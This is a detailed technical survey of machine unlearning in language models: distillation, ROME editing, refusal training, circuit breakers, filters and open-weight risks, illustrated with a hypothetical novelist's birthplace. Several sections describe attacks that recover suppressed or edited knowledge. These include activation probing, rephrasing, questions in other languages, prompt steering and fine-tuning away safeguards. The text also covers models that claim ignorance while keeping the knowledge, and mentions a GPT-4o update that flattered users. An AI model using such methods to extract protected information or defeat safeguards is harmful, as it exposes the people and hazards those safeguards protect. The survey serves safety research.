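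Lee and colleagues then trained a new model (the student), starting from random parameters, on the outputs of an unlearned model (the teacher). The student behaved like the teacher, but fine-tuning restored the unwanted ability much less easily. The student starts with no old knowledge to suppress, so it can learn only what the teacher's outputs show. However, it can also learn anything that unlearning failed to suppress in the teacher. If the teacher still gives Riga a probability of 0.40, the student will learn to do so too.

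Training a new model also takes much more computation than most unlearning methods. Lee and colleagues reduce the computation by starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its parameters. More noise makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but repairing the model then takes more training. Even this method would be hard to justify for a single request like Varn's, but a developer might find it worthwhile for removing a whole hazardous subject once, before release.

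### Whether suppression is enough

Most surveys group unlearning methods by technique. In *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) group them by whether the methods are meant to remove knowledge or to suppress its effects. They note that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice suppress its effects instead, and they ask whether true removal is necessary.

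The difference between removed and hidden knowledge may not matter for some deployments. People who use a chatbot over the internet can send text and read the replies, but they can't attach a probe or reset a neuron. If the developer also offers no fine-tuning, they can't carry out most of the attacks described above. Gupta and colleagues found that asking their 40 questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, which is low enough to give good protection against someone who is merely curious.

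Suppression can also do less damage than removal. In Samanta and colleagues' network, suppression left feature A intact, whereas deleting the shared axis did not. A developer who insists on removal may lose useful knowledge that suppression would have kept, and gain protection only against attacks that the model's users cannot carry out.

The argument is weaker for users who are trying to get the information. Gupta and colleagues' adversarial questions used only text, and most of them succeeded. A home address is not well protected if a patient stalker will find it, even if a casual reader won't. A developer can add filters and watch for suspicious questions, as with refusal training, but then the safety of the address depends on the whole system rather than on the unlearning.

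Suppression can also fail later, because the fact is still in the model and developers routinely fine-tune their models, which can expose it. In Varn's case, the developer might train the chatbot a year later on biographies of other Latvian writers, which would accidentally come close to repeating Deeb and Roger's test. The developer would have to test for Riga again after every such update.

If the developer publishes the parameters, suppression offers very little protection. Anyone can then fine-tune the model or edit its activations as often as they like without being noticed, and the developer cannot correct copies already downloaded.

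## Model editing: replacing an answer

Model editing changes a model so that it gives a specified new answer. Developers mostly use it to correct facts that are wrong or out of date, such as which team a footballer plays for. The best-known editing methods change the parameters that seem to hold one fact, so they also look like a natural way to remove facts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, define the task by the answers the edited model must give. Let $f$ be the original model, $f'$ the edited model and $y^*$ the new answer, and let $S$ contain the question and all its rephrasings. Then

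$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x \in S \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \end{cases}$$

Researchers usually test an edit with three measures, which *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) lists as reliability, generalization and locality. Suppose the developer edits the model to change Ilse Varn's birthplace from Riga to Oslo. The edit is reliable if the model now completes "Ilse Varn was born in" with "Oslo". It generalizes if the model also completes "Varn's birthplace is" with "Oslo". It is local if the model still gives Riga as the birthplace of other writers born there and still gives the correct titles of Varn's novels.

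### How ROME changes one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the name in a prompt until the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Across 1,000 facts, the researchers found that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers were especially important at the last token of the name.

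Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix $W$ in such a block as a store of key-value pairs. The key $k$ is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model reads the end of a name. The value $Wk$ is the output, which carries information about whoever has that name.

To edit Varn's birthplace, the developer first needs her key, $k_*$. The program puts 50 short random texts in front of "Ilse Varn", records the key each time and takes the average. It then searches for a value, $v_*$, that would make the model complete "Ilse Varn was born in" with "Oslo". A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Ilse Varn is a" close to the original ones, so that she remains a novelist. The last step changes the matrix:

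$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) reports that ROME estimates it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. Of all the matrices that give exactly $v_*$ for Varn's key, $\hat{W}$ is the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least. For any other key $k$, the value changes by

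$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for Varn's own key, so her value changes completely. Suppose keys had only two numbers, the first common to all writers and the second rare. Varn's key is (1, 1) and another writer's is (1, 0). If $C$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the fraction for the other writer is 0.1/1.1, about 0.09. Without $C$ it would be 0.5, and the edit would move the other writer's value halfway from Riga to Oslo.

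Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for nearly 100% of the original questions and 96.4% of rephrasings. For questions about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original questions, but only 40.4% on questions about similar subjects.

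None of these scores measures whether the edit removed the old answer. A model that gave Oslo a probability of 0.51 and Riga 0.49 would pass the first test, although ROME's average margin was much larger. The new value only has to outweigh what other layers contribute, and those layers may still favour Riga. Each edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues explain that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement beginning with Seattle need separate edits. So after the edit to Oslo, a user who asks for a novelist born in Riga might still get Varn's name.

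### Two specifications

Li, Wang and colleagues write unlearning in almost the same form as editing. If $y$ is the old answer, the new model must satisfy

$$f'(x) \begin{cases} \ne y & \text{if } x \in S \\ = f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \end{cases}$$

The second line is the same as before. The first line differs because editing requires one particular answer, while unlearning only rules one out.

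| Answer to "Where was Ilse Varn born?" | Edit to Oslo | Unlearning of Riga, by this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Riga | Fails | Fails |
| Oslo | Passes | Passes |
| Tallinn | Fails | Passes |
| "I don't know" | Fails | Passes |
| A string of meaningless tokens | Fails | Passes |

Every edit that successfully changes the model's answer therefore passes this output test for unlearning. But the test covers only the model's outputs, and even as a definition of unlearning at that level it is weak, because it accepts gibberish. Li, Wang and colleagues add that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining, although a retrained model may still answer Riga and so fail this test.

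### The Harry Potter experiment

A developer who borrows the idea of a replacement answer has to choose the replacement. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted the word a model would predict if it had never read the Harry Potter books, which they call the generic prediction. Simply making the original word less likely would not produce this. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all its probability to Ron or Hermione, so making Ron less likely mostly makes Hermione more likely.

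Their target was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and pretraining it again would have taken about 184,000 GPU-hours. They estimated the generic predictions instead. GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 terms from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Tom" for "Ron" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They replaced the terms in the text and recorded the original model's logits, $z$, for the next token. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books and recorded its logits on the unaltered text, $z_{\text{books}}$. The two combine as

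$$z_{\text{generic}} = z - \alpha \max(0,\; z_{\text{books}} - z)$$

with $\alpha = 5$. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies", the token "magic" has a logit of 6 in the first list and 8 in the second, while "art" has 4 in both. The generic logits are then −4 for "magic" and 4 for "art", so "art" becomes the target. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model to predict such targets after the unaltered text, which took about one GPU-hour.

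Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's familiarity with the Harry Potter books on 300 prompts, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%. This was an early sign that a developer could change a model's behaviour on a whole subject with little compute, but they warned that their prompts might miss more adversarial ways of extracting the knowledge. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported that simply asking in Russian who Harry Potter is led the model to describe a character from J. K. Rowling's novels.

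The replacement answers also introduced falsehoods. The model's output now described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director", and *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports an answer stating that no book series of that name exists. A model never trained on text about the books might make the same mistakes, so these answers are consistent with successful imitation, but they show that imitating such a model is a poor way to keep a chatbot truthful.

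### A refusal as the new answer

Li, Wang and colleagues avoid invented answers by editing the model to refuse instead. They treat a sentence such as "I don't know" as the "empty" answer, so unlearning becomes a special case of editing. A related method, *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), maps the target knowledge to a "safe state" chosen in advance.

The study compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods, using two models and two sets of questions. The table shows some results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after the methods were applied to make it unlearn 40 facts from pretraining. The scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the output. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82.

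| Method | Target questions | Target questions, rephrased | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

AlphaEdit changes the parameters only in directions that should not affect the knowledge being preserved. It did best overall here, without the retain set that gradient ascent with retain training needs. ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed to edit one fact at a time, broke the model. It worked much better when Li, Wang and colleagues joined five questions into one and gave them a single refusal. Joining questions suits unlearning because many questions can share the same refusal, whereas ordinary edits each need their own answer.

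The advantage did not hold in every setting. On facts about invented contracts that the Llama model had learned in fine-tuning, AlphaEdit lowered the score on other questions from 1.00 to 0.25, while gradient ascent with retain training lowered it only to 0.80. WISE did well on the Llama model's pretrained facts, but on Mistral's pretrained facts it reduced the score on other questions to 0.13.

A low score also did not guarantee a sensible answer. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit output "204 years ago". Li, Wang and colleagues then had the model generate a suitable refusal for each question before the edit, and 20 human raters judged AlphaEdit's new answers more trustworthy than its earlier ones. They rated WISE's new answers slightly less trustworthy than before, but still higher than any other method's.

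These tests support using editing methods as a baseline for changing answers, but they do not test whether knowledge has been removed. The difference is especially clear in WISE, which stores edits in a separate side memory and keeps the original parameters. If the edited model outputs that it has no information about an author, those parameters may still contain that information.

### The old answer after an edit

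Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, looked for old answers in edited models. They counted an attack as successful if the old answer was among 20 candidates it collected. This is a reasonable standard for private information, because a persistent caller could try all 20 candidates for Varn's phone number.

One attack applies the model's decoder to the activations of the middle layers and collects the most probable tokens. Another rephrases the question and samples several answers. After ROME edits to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model that targeted an empty response, attacks on the activations recovered up to 38% of the edited facts and rephrasing recovered 29%.

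Patil and colleagues also compared three targets for the ROME edit: a false answer, an empty response (the word "dummy") and a lower probability for the old answer. The table gives the share of old answers that each attack recovered on CounterFact and on zsRE, a set of questions based on Wikipedia.

| Target of the edit | CounterFact, activations | CounterFact, rephrasing | zsRE, activations | zsRE, rephrasing |
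|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 99.2% | 20.1% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Empty response | 36.8% | 29.0% | 36.8% | 13.0% |
| Old answer made less probable | 22.2% | 22.8% | 41.4% | 15.6% |

On CounterFact, replacing the old answer with a false one gave the best protection against rephrased questions but the worst against attacks that read the model's activations. On zsRE, it gave the best protection against both. But with MEMIT, a version of ROME that changes several layers, 89.7% of the old answers on zsRE were still readable from the activations after this replacement. Some of these recoveries may be lucky guesses, since 20 candidates can cover most plausible answers to an easy question. Luck cannot explain the difference between 99.2% and 22.2%, because the questions and the number of guesses were the same.

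Also training the middle layers to spread their probability evenly over all tokens lowered recovery of answers from the activations to 1.7% on CounterFact, but rephrasing still recovered 27.9%.

More recent work has found ways to recover many edited facts at once. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a sparse mask, trained on a small set of edits, can restore the original answers to other edited questions. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) leaves the parameters unchanged and learns a signal in the prompt that steers the edited model back to its old answers. Across three models and five editing techniques, it recovered the original answers for about 80% of the edited facts not used to learn the signal. Dingeto's criterion counts a fact as concealed if a prompt can bring it back, so by that criterion most of these edits had concealed the old facts.

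Later fine-tuning may also weaken an edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts from pretraining, probably because the edit is stored in one layer while the original knowledge is spread over several. If the developer fine-tunes the chatbot again, the edit to Oslo could weaken while traces of Riga remain in other layers.

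### Where in the model to edit

The choice of layers to edit may affect how much of the old answer remains. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it and put it into words. Methods such as Meng and colleagues' tracing select components by their effect on the final output. Guo, Syed and colleagues suspected that this tends to select the extraction parts, and that changing those would leave the fact in place.

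They tested this on three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, teaching them a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In each run they fine-tuned only the selected parts of the model. They then used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on the true sports of half the athletes and asking it about the other half. The retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when they selected the parts by output, and about 20% when they selected the lookup layers.

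Probing results supported the same conclusion. After the output-based edits, a probe on the early layers could still identify almost every athlete's true sport. After the lookup edits, it could do so for fewer athletes, and the new sport appeared in earlier layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

This is good evidence that location matters, although the experiment used fine-tuning, so it does not directly test ROME's formula. It is also unclear how far the result extends. The athletes played one of only three sports, which made the lookup layers easy to find with probes. On CounterFact, retraining recovered hardly anything wherever the edit was made, so the test could not show which location was better.

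### What else has to change

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. If Lionel Messi moves from a team in Paris to one in Miami, his league and country of residence change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts the model must add, change or delete to stay consistent with it. Their benchmark checks whether a model makes these changes and leaves alone facts that should stay the same, such as who someone's mother is.

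The tests included only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only related questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME and two other methods averaged between 38% and 66%. In a sample of ROME's failures, 20.5% to 27% of the responses still gave the old answer, depending on the model. For example, a model edited to say that Varn was born in Oslo might still name Latvia as Varn's country of birth.

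Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", produced the most consistent answers. This method leaves every parameter unchanged, so it removes nothing from the model.

*ThinkEval* (2025) proposes deep editing, a standard closer to unlearning. It resembles the closure condition for deep unlearning, but covers only deductions of up to $n$ steps.

For Varn, a consistent edit would do more damage than an inconsistent one, because a novelist born in Oslo could not have won her prize. To make the new birthplace fit, the model would have to lose the fact that she won, change the prize's rule or invent an exception. It would also have to call her Norwegian-born. Unlearning may require the model to lose part of the clue, but it never requires the model to put a false statement in its place.

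### When an edit counts as unlearning

Varn asked the developer to remove a true fact, that she was born in Riga. If the model now answers "Oslo" and a probe can still read "Riga", the developer has kept the fact she objected to and added a falsehood about her. The falsehood would remain even if every trace of Riga were gone. An edit would be the right response if she had been born in Oslo and her posts were wrong. She would then want the model to give the correct city, and a trace of Riga in a middle layer would matter only if it later reached the output.

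Editing the model to answer "I don't know" avoids inventing a birthplace, but it counts as knowledge unlearning only if the developer can show that the model no longer holds the original one. The tests would have to include reversed questions, questions about the prize and attempts to recover Riga from inside the model. The usual three measures of editing cover none of these.

Editing tools do not require a false answer. In ROME, the developer could search for a value $v_*$ that makes four cities equally likely, as they might be for a model that had never read about Varn, and then update the matrix with the same formula. Equal probabilities would be a better target for unlearning than Oslo, but the developer would still have to check whether the model could still produce Riga through other layers or from the clue in document 4.

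## Refusal training: declining to answer

Model editing changes the answer to a particular question. Safety fine-tuning teaches the model a policy, or a rule for deciding which requests to answer, which to decline and in what words. Refusal training is the part of safety fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes this kind of training as selecting the behaviour a developer wants from a model's much wider knowledge. In one of its examples, the model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Removing that knowledge altogether would leave the model unable to recognise the mistake and correct it.

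### How a refusal becomes the preferred answer

Before 2023, developers usually trained such a policy in two stages. They collected human judgements about which of two responses was better and trained a second model to turn these into a numerical reward. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced both stages with a single loss. Their method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from which NPO was later adapted. Each example has a request $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and the loss is

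$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_0$ stands for the original model's probabilities, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

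To teach refusal, the developer trains the model on pairs of responses in which the refusal is marked as preferred. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) built such pairs for hazardous subjects. For each hazardous question, they marked one of 80 refusals as preferred and the correct answer as rejected. For related questions that the model should still answer, they marked the correct answer as preferred and the refusal as rejected.

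Suppose the original model, when asked "Where was Ilse Varn born?", gives Riga a probability of 0.93, three other cities 0.02 each, and a refusal 0.01. Both fractions start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.39 if training raises the probability of a refusal to 0.90 and lowers that of Riga to 0.05. The loss also falls, to 0.61, if the probability of a refusal rises only to 0.05 and that of Riga falls only to 0.90, so a lower loss does not guarantee that the model declines.

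DPO rests on a formula for the ideal policy. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for giving response $y$ to request $x$, the best policy is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model's probabilities are still in the formula. Suppose the reward is 1 for declining and 0 for naming any city. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model then declines 99.6% of the time. When it does name a city, it names Riga 94% of the time, exactly as the original model would. Pairs that reject "Riga" by name would lower that share, but nothing in the objective requires the model to lose the fact. Data unlearning compares the new model with one that never saw the records, whereas DPO ties it to the model that did.

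### A rule about requests, or a target

Refusal training requires a rule for which requests the model should decline. Knowledge unlearning instead aims to remove specified knowledge, and if it succeeds, the model no longer has that knowledge to withhold.

In Varn's case, the developer could train the chatbot to decline questions about her birthplace. A user who asks where she was born then gets a refusal. But if the same user asks for a list of novelists born in Riga, the model may well include her, because the request doesn't mention her and looks harmless, so the refusal training doesn't cover it.

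The developer could widen the rule to cover any response that connects Varn with Riga. The model would then have to leave her off the list, which it can do reliably only if it retains the fact that she was born there. A more thorough refusal policy therefore depends more on the knowledge it hides. After successful unlearning, Varn would be no more likely to appear on a list of Riga novelists than on a list of Tallinn novelists.

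Developers often keep the knowledge in the model deliberately, because refusals can depend on who is asking, whereas unlearning removes the information for everyone. A model can refuse to give a stranger a full biography of Varn but write one for Varn's publicist. It can also answer a verified vaccine researcher's question and decline the same question from an anonymous account.

Refusal training also requires someone to decide which requests the model should decline. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must not help with bomb-making should refuse only requests for step-by-step instructions or also questions about a broader range of chemistry. Maini and colleagues mention that researchers sometimes describe removing bad behaviour as unlearning. They call this "behavior level" unlearning and leave it out of TOFU, which covers only information about people.

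### Training on "I don't know"

Some unlearning methods are a form of refusal training. Maini and colleagues included one among TOFU's four baselines. They replaced each answer in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", then trained the model on these pairs and the retain set with the ordinary training loss. They also tried DPO but found it unstable. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also uses 100 refusals, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat a single sentence, and translates them for its tests in other languages.

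On TOFU, refusal training first damaged the model's general usefulness and raised its forget quality, bringing it closer to the retrained model. Later, usefulness gradually recovered and forget quality fell again. Even perfect refusal training would not be data unlearning, because a model that never saw an author usually makes up an answer instead of declining.

A model can also say "I don't know" when it does know. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology. A model trained to say it didn't know often did so, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed high. They describe such knowledge as masked.

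They also checked whether refusals lasted by following up with a second query in the same conversation whenever a model declined a question. The table shows how often models declined at first and how often they declined both times.

| Model | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
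| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, uses RMU's forget loss but replaces the random direction with one taken from the model's activations on 20 prompts it had declined to answer. The refusals lasted better, but they call a lasting refusal necessary but not sufficient for honesty, and they did not test whether relearning restores the knowledge.

In a multiple-choice version, Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods chose it very often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it was instead a remark about liking the weather in California. With the options shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the remark 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

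Gu and colleagues want an unlearned model to respond that it lacks the removed information, but none of the definitions of unlearning requires this. A model with no information about Varn might still name a city at random. "I don't know" would be an accurate answer after unlearning, but the model might need refusal training to produce it.

### Circuit breakers

According to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, refusal training has a weakness. Once an attacker gets past the initial refusal, the internal states that produce harmful text are still available. Their method disrupts those states directly. The developer collects harmful responses, $x_s$, and ordinary conversations, $x_r$, and minimises

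$$c_s \max\left(0, \cos(h_0(x_s), h_\theta(x_s))\right) + c_r \lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r) \rVert$$

As in RMU, $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ are the original and new activations. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the original activations are (4, 1), new activations of (−1, 4) bring the first term to zero. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its starting value while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same value.

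Zou and colleagues developed this loss from RMU's. They also tried RMU's random direction, but found that right angles gave a better balance between robustness and ability. The training data include harmful responses without the requests that led to them, because a model with refusal training would otherwise tend to decline. The developer therefore has to specify the outputs to block, rather than every request that might lead to them. Training on text that connects Varn with Riga could in principle also stop the model from naming her in the list of novelists.

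Zou and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, averaging over nine kinds of attack and one test without an attack. Circuit breakers lowered the average rate from 76.7% to 9.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed.

These results show that the models stopped producing harmful text, but they don't show that the models lost the knowledge behind it. Dingeto's recognition test, described earlier, still found most of the right answers in a model with circuit breakers, but far fewer in a model trained with RMU. The two models had different training data, so the difference may not come from their loss functions.

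### Filters and instructions

A developer can also withhold an answer without changing the model. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested simple instructions and filters on three unlearning benchmarks.

In the Harry Potter test, each question was preceded by a short instruction to answer as if the model had never known about the books. This halved the familiarity score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and worked better on larger models. But it also reduced the smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.7% to 18.9%.

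On TOFU the instruction had no effect, so the researchers had GPT-4 read each response and block any that contained information about the forgotten authors. This blocked between 92% and 98% of the answers about those authors and let through more than 99% of the others. With ten authors to forget, a weaker filter, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, also blocked nearly all the answers about them, but it let through only 9.9% of the answers about other authors.

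Thaker and colleagues accept that a filter cannot meet a definition that compares the model's parameters with those of a retrained model. They defend filters by arguing that if the old parameters are already public, nobody can withdraw them, and private information is exposed whatever the developer does to the next version. If the parameters are not public, users see only the output, and a filter can keep private information out of it as well as unlearning can. This assumes that users ask ordinary questions and don't try to get round the filter, and that the developer never publishes the model.

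Researchers still use filters as a baseline. *ICCU* tests them under a series of unlearning requests, so each filter has to cover everyone who has asked so far. One of its filters receives the full list of names with every question. To hide Varn's birthplace this way, the developer would have to keep a permanent record that she had asked for something to be forgotten.

### Deletion and refusal together

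In *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues proposed combining deletion with refusal. They argue that deletion often leaves a model producing gibberish or false answers, and that refusal alone leaves the knowledge in the model. Their method weakens the model's response to the forget set, then uses the weak response as a signal to decline.

The signal is a quantity called the energy. In its simplest form, for logits $z_v$, it is

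$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

If Riga has a logit of 6 and three other cities each have a logit of 2, the energy is −6.05. If all four logits are 2, the model favours no city and the energy is −3.39. Yang and colleagues take higher energy as a sign that the model lacks an answer.

Training combines the ordinary loss on the retain set with a penalty whenever the energy is too low on a forget text or too high on a retain text. Both limits are energies computed from the original model's logits. The limit for forget texts uses the half of the vocabulary with the lowest logits, as if the tokens the model favoured were missing, and the limit for retain texts uses the half with the highest logits. When the trained model responds to a user, the program averages the highest token energies in the response. If the average exceeds a threshold halfway between the two limits, the program sends the user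 a refusal instead.

On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, the energy threshold identified every question about them for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with or without adversarial prompts. The results on two other benchmarks were as follows.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, accuracy | 64.6% | 25.7% |
| WMDP computer security, accuracy | 39.2% | 27.4% |
| MMLU, accuracy (same model) | 58.5% | 52.6% |
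| MUSE news, knowledge of forget texts | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| MUSE news, utility | 54.3 | 39.1 |

The method's MMLU score was the best of the seven compared, but still almost six points below the original model's. A retrained model scores 33.1 for knowledge on the MUSE news articles and 55.0 for utility, so the method suppresses knowledge strongly but imitates retraining poorly.

A high energy alone also does not show that a model has lost knowledge, because energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 3 from all four logits in the example raises the energy from −6.05 to −3.05, which is higher than for a model that favours no city, but Riga keeps the same probability of about 95%. In the experiments, training must have done more than shift every logit equally, because such a shift would not have lowered multiple-choice accuracy.

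### Two ways of hiding

There is more reason to combine unlearning with refusal training if the two do different things inside the model. However, Łucki and colleagues found that unlearning methods, much like safety training, mostly obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Later evidence suggests that unlearning and refusal can rely on separate mechanisms. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) examines methods that, like RMU, change a model's activations on the texts to be forgotten along a chosen direction. When the direction was random, unlearning hardly affected how often the model refused. When the direction was associated with refusal, adding it made the model decline harmless instructions, and removing it stopped the model from declining harmful ones. Gu and colleagues' figures fit this account, because the RMU model did badly on the hazardous questions but almost never declined to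 answer them.

This doesn't contradict Łucki and colleagues, since refusal training and unlearning can hide the same knowledge in different ways. But it means that defeating the refusals doesn't necessarily undo the unlearning, so a developer may gain some protection from using both.

### Served models and public weights

A developer who serves a model over the internet can put filters around it, watch for misuse and correct mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download that model's parameters (also called weights).

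Both Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) point out that users can run a model without its filters once the weights are public. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but users can fine-tune it away. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

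By that measure, most unlearning is little better than refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering the pretraining data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after pretraining did. It also found that filtering works well combined with some of those methods.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. To test this, they fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on all the text. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

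| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

RMU added little to filtering at either size, while DETER's advantage grew with model size. DETER also did less damage than RMU to the larger model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject the model was meant to keep. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data, so a determined user could soon overcome the protections in even the most resistant model. The method also has to start during pretraining, so it can't be used for requests that arrive afterwards.

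A refusal policy is therefore much more useful to Varn when the developer serves the model as a chatbot than when it publishes the weights. If someone notices that the chatbot names her in a list of Riga novelists, the developer can extend the rule or add a filter for every user. With published weights, the correction reaches only the people who choose to download the new version.

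## Which task a request calls for, and what to call it

Researchers have used the word "unlearning" for everything from full retraining to output filters. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for data unlearning and rename the rest. They would call gradient ascent and NPO "suppression", because these methods lower the probability of chosen outputs, and RMU "obfuscation", because it makes the model unreliable on chosen inputs. Training a model to give replacement answers would be "editing", and training it to refuse would be "alignment", a general name for shaping a model's behaviour to fit what people want.

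Yoon and colleagues' main complaint is that some papers cite a legal duty to delete data, then report only that the model no longer gives the expected answers. Methods that block answers do best on such a test, which encourages researchers to build more of them. TOFU comes with a retrained model for comparison, but Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that used TOFU and left that model out.

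They also argue that only data unlearning has a target that doesn't depend on somebody's policy. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. A list of records is unambiguous, and retraining without those records defines what the new model should be like.

### Objections to the narrow meaning

Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that "making the model forget" describes refusals and edits well enough, and that these techniques are useful and don't require the training data. They agree that the techniques are useful, but answer that the aims of refusals and edits rest on subjective choices, while a forget set is definite. This is only partly right, because someone also has to choose the records in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who wants her pictures removed from a training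 set. The developer must decide whether to also remove family photographs, or pictures in which she is only in the background. Once the developer has made that choice, data unlearning does have an advantage, because nobody has to decide what the model should still know.

Others object that it is enough for a model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues agree where the only goal is to control outputs, but point out that a fixed set of prompts cannot show whether the training data still affects the model. Their reply succeeds because developers can still choose suppression, as long as they don't describe it as something else.

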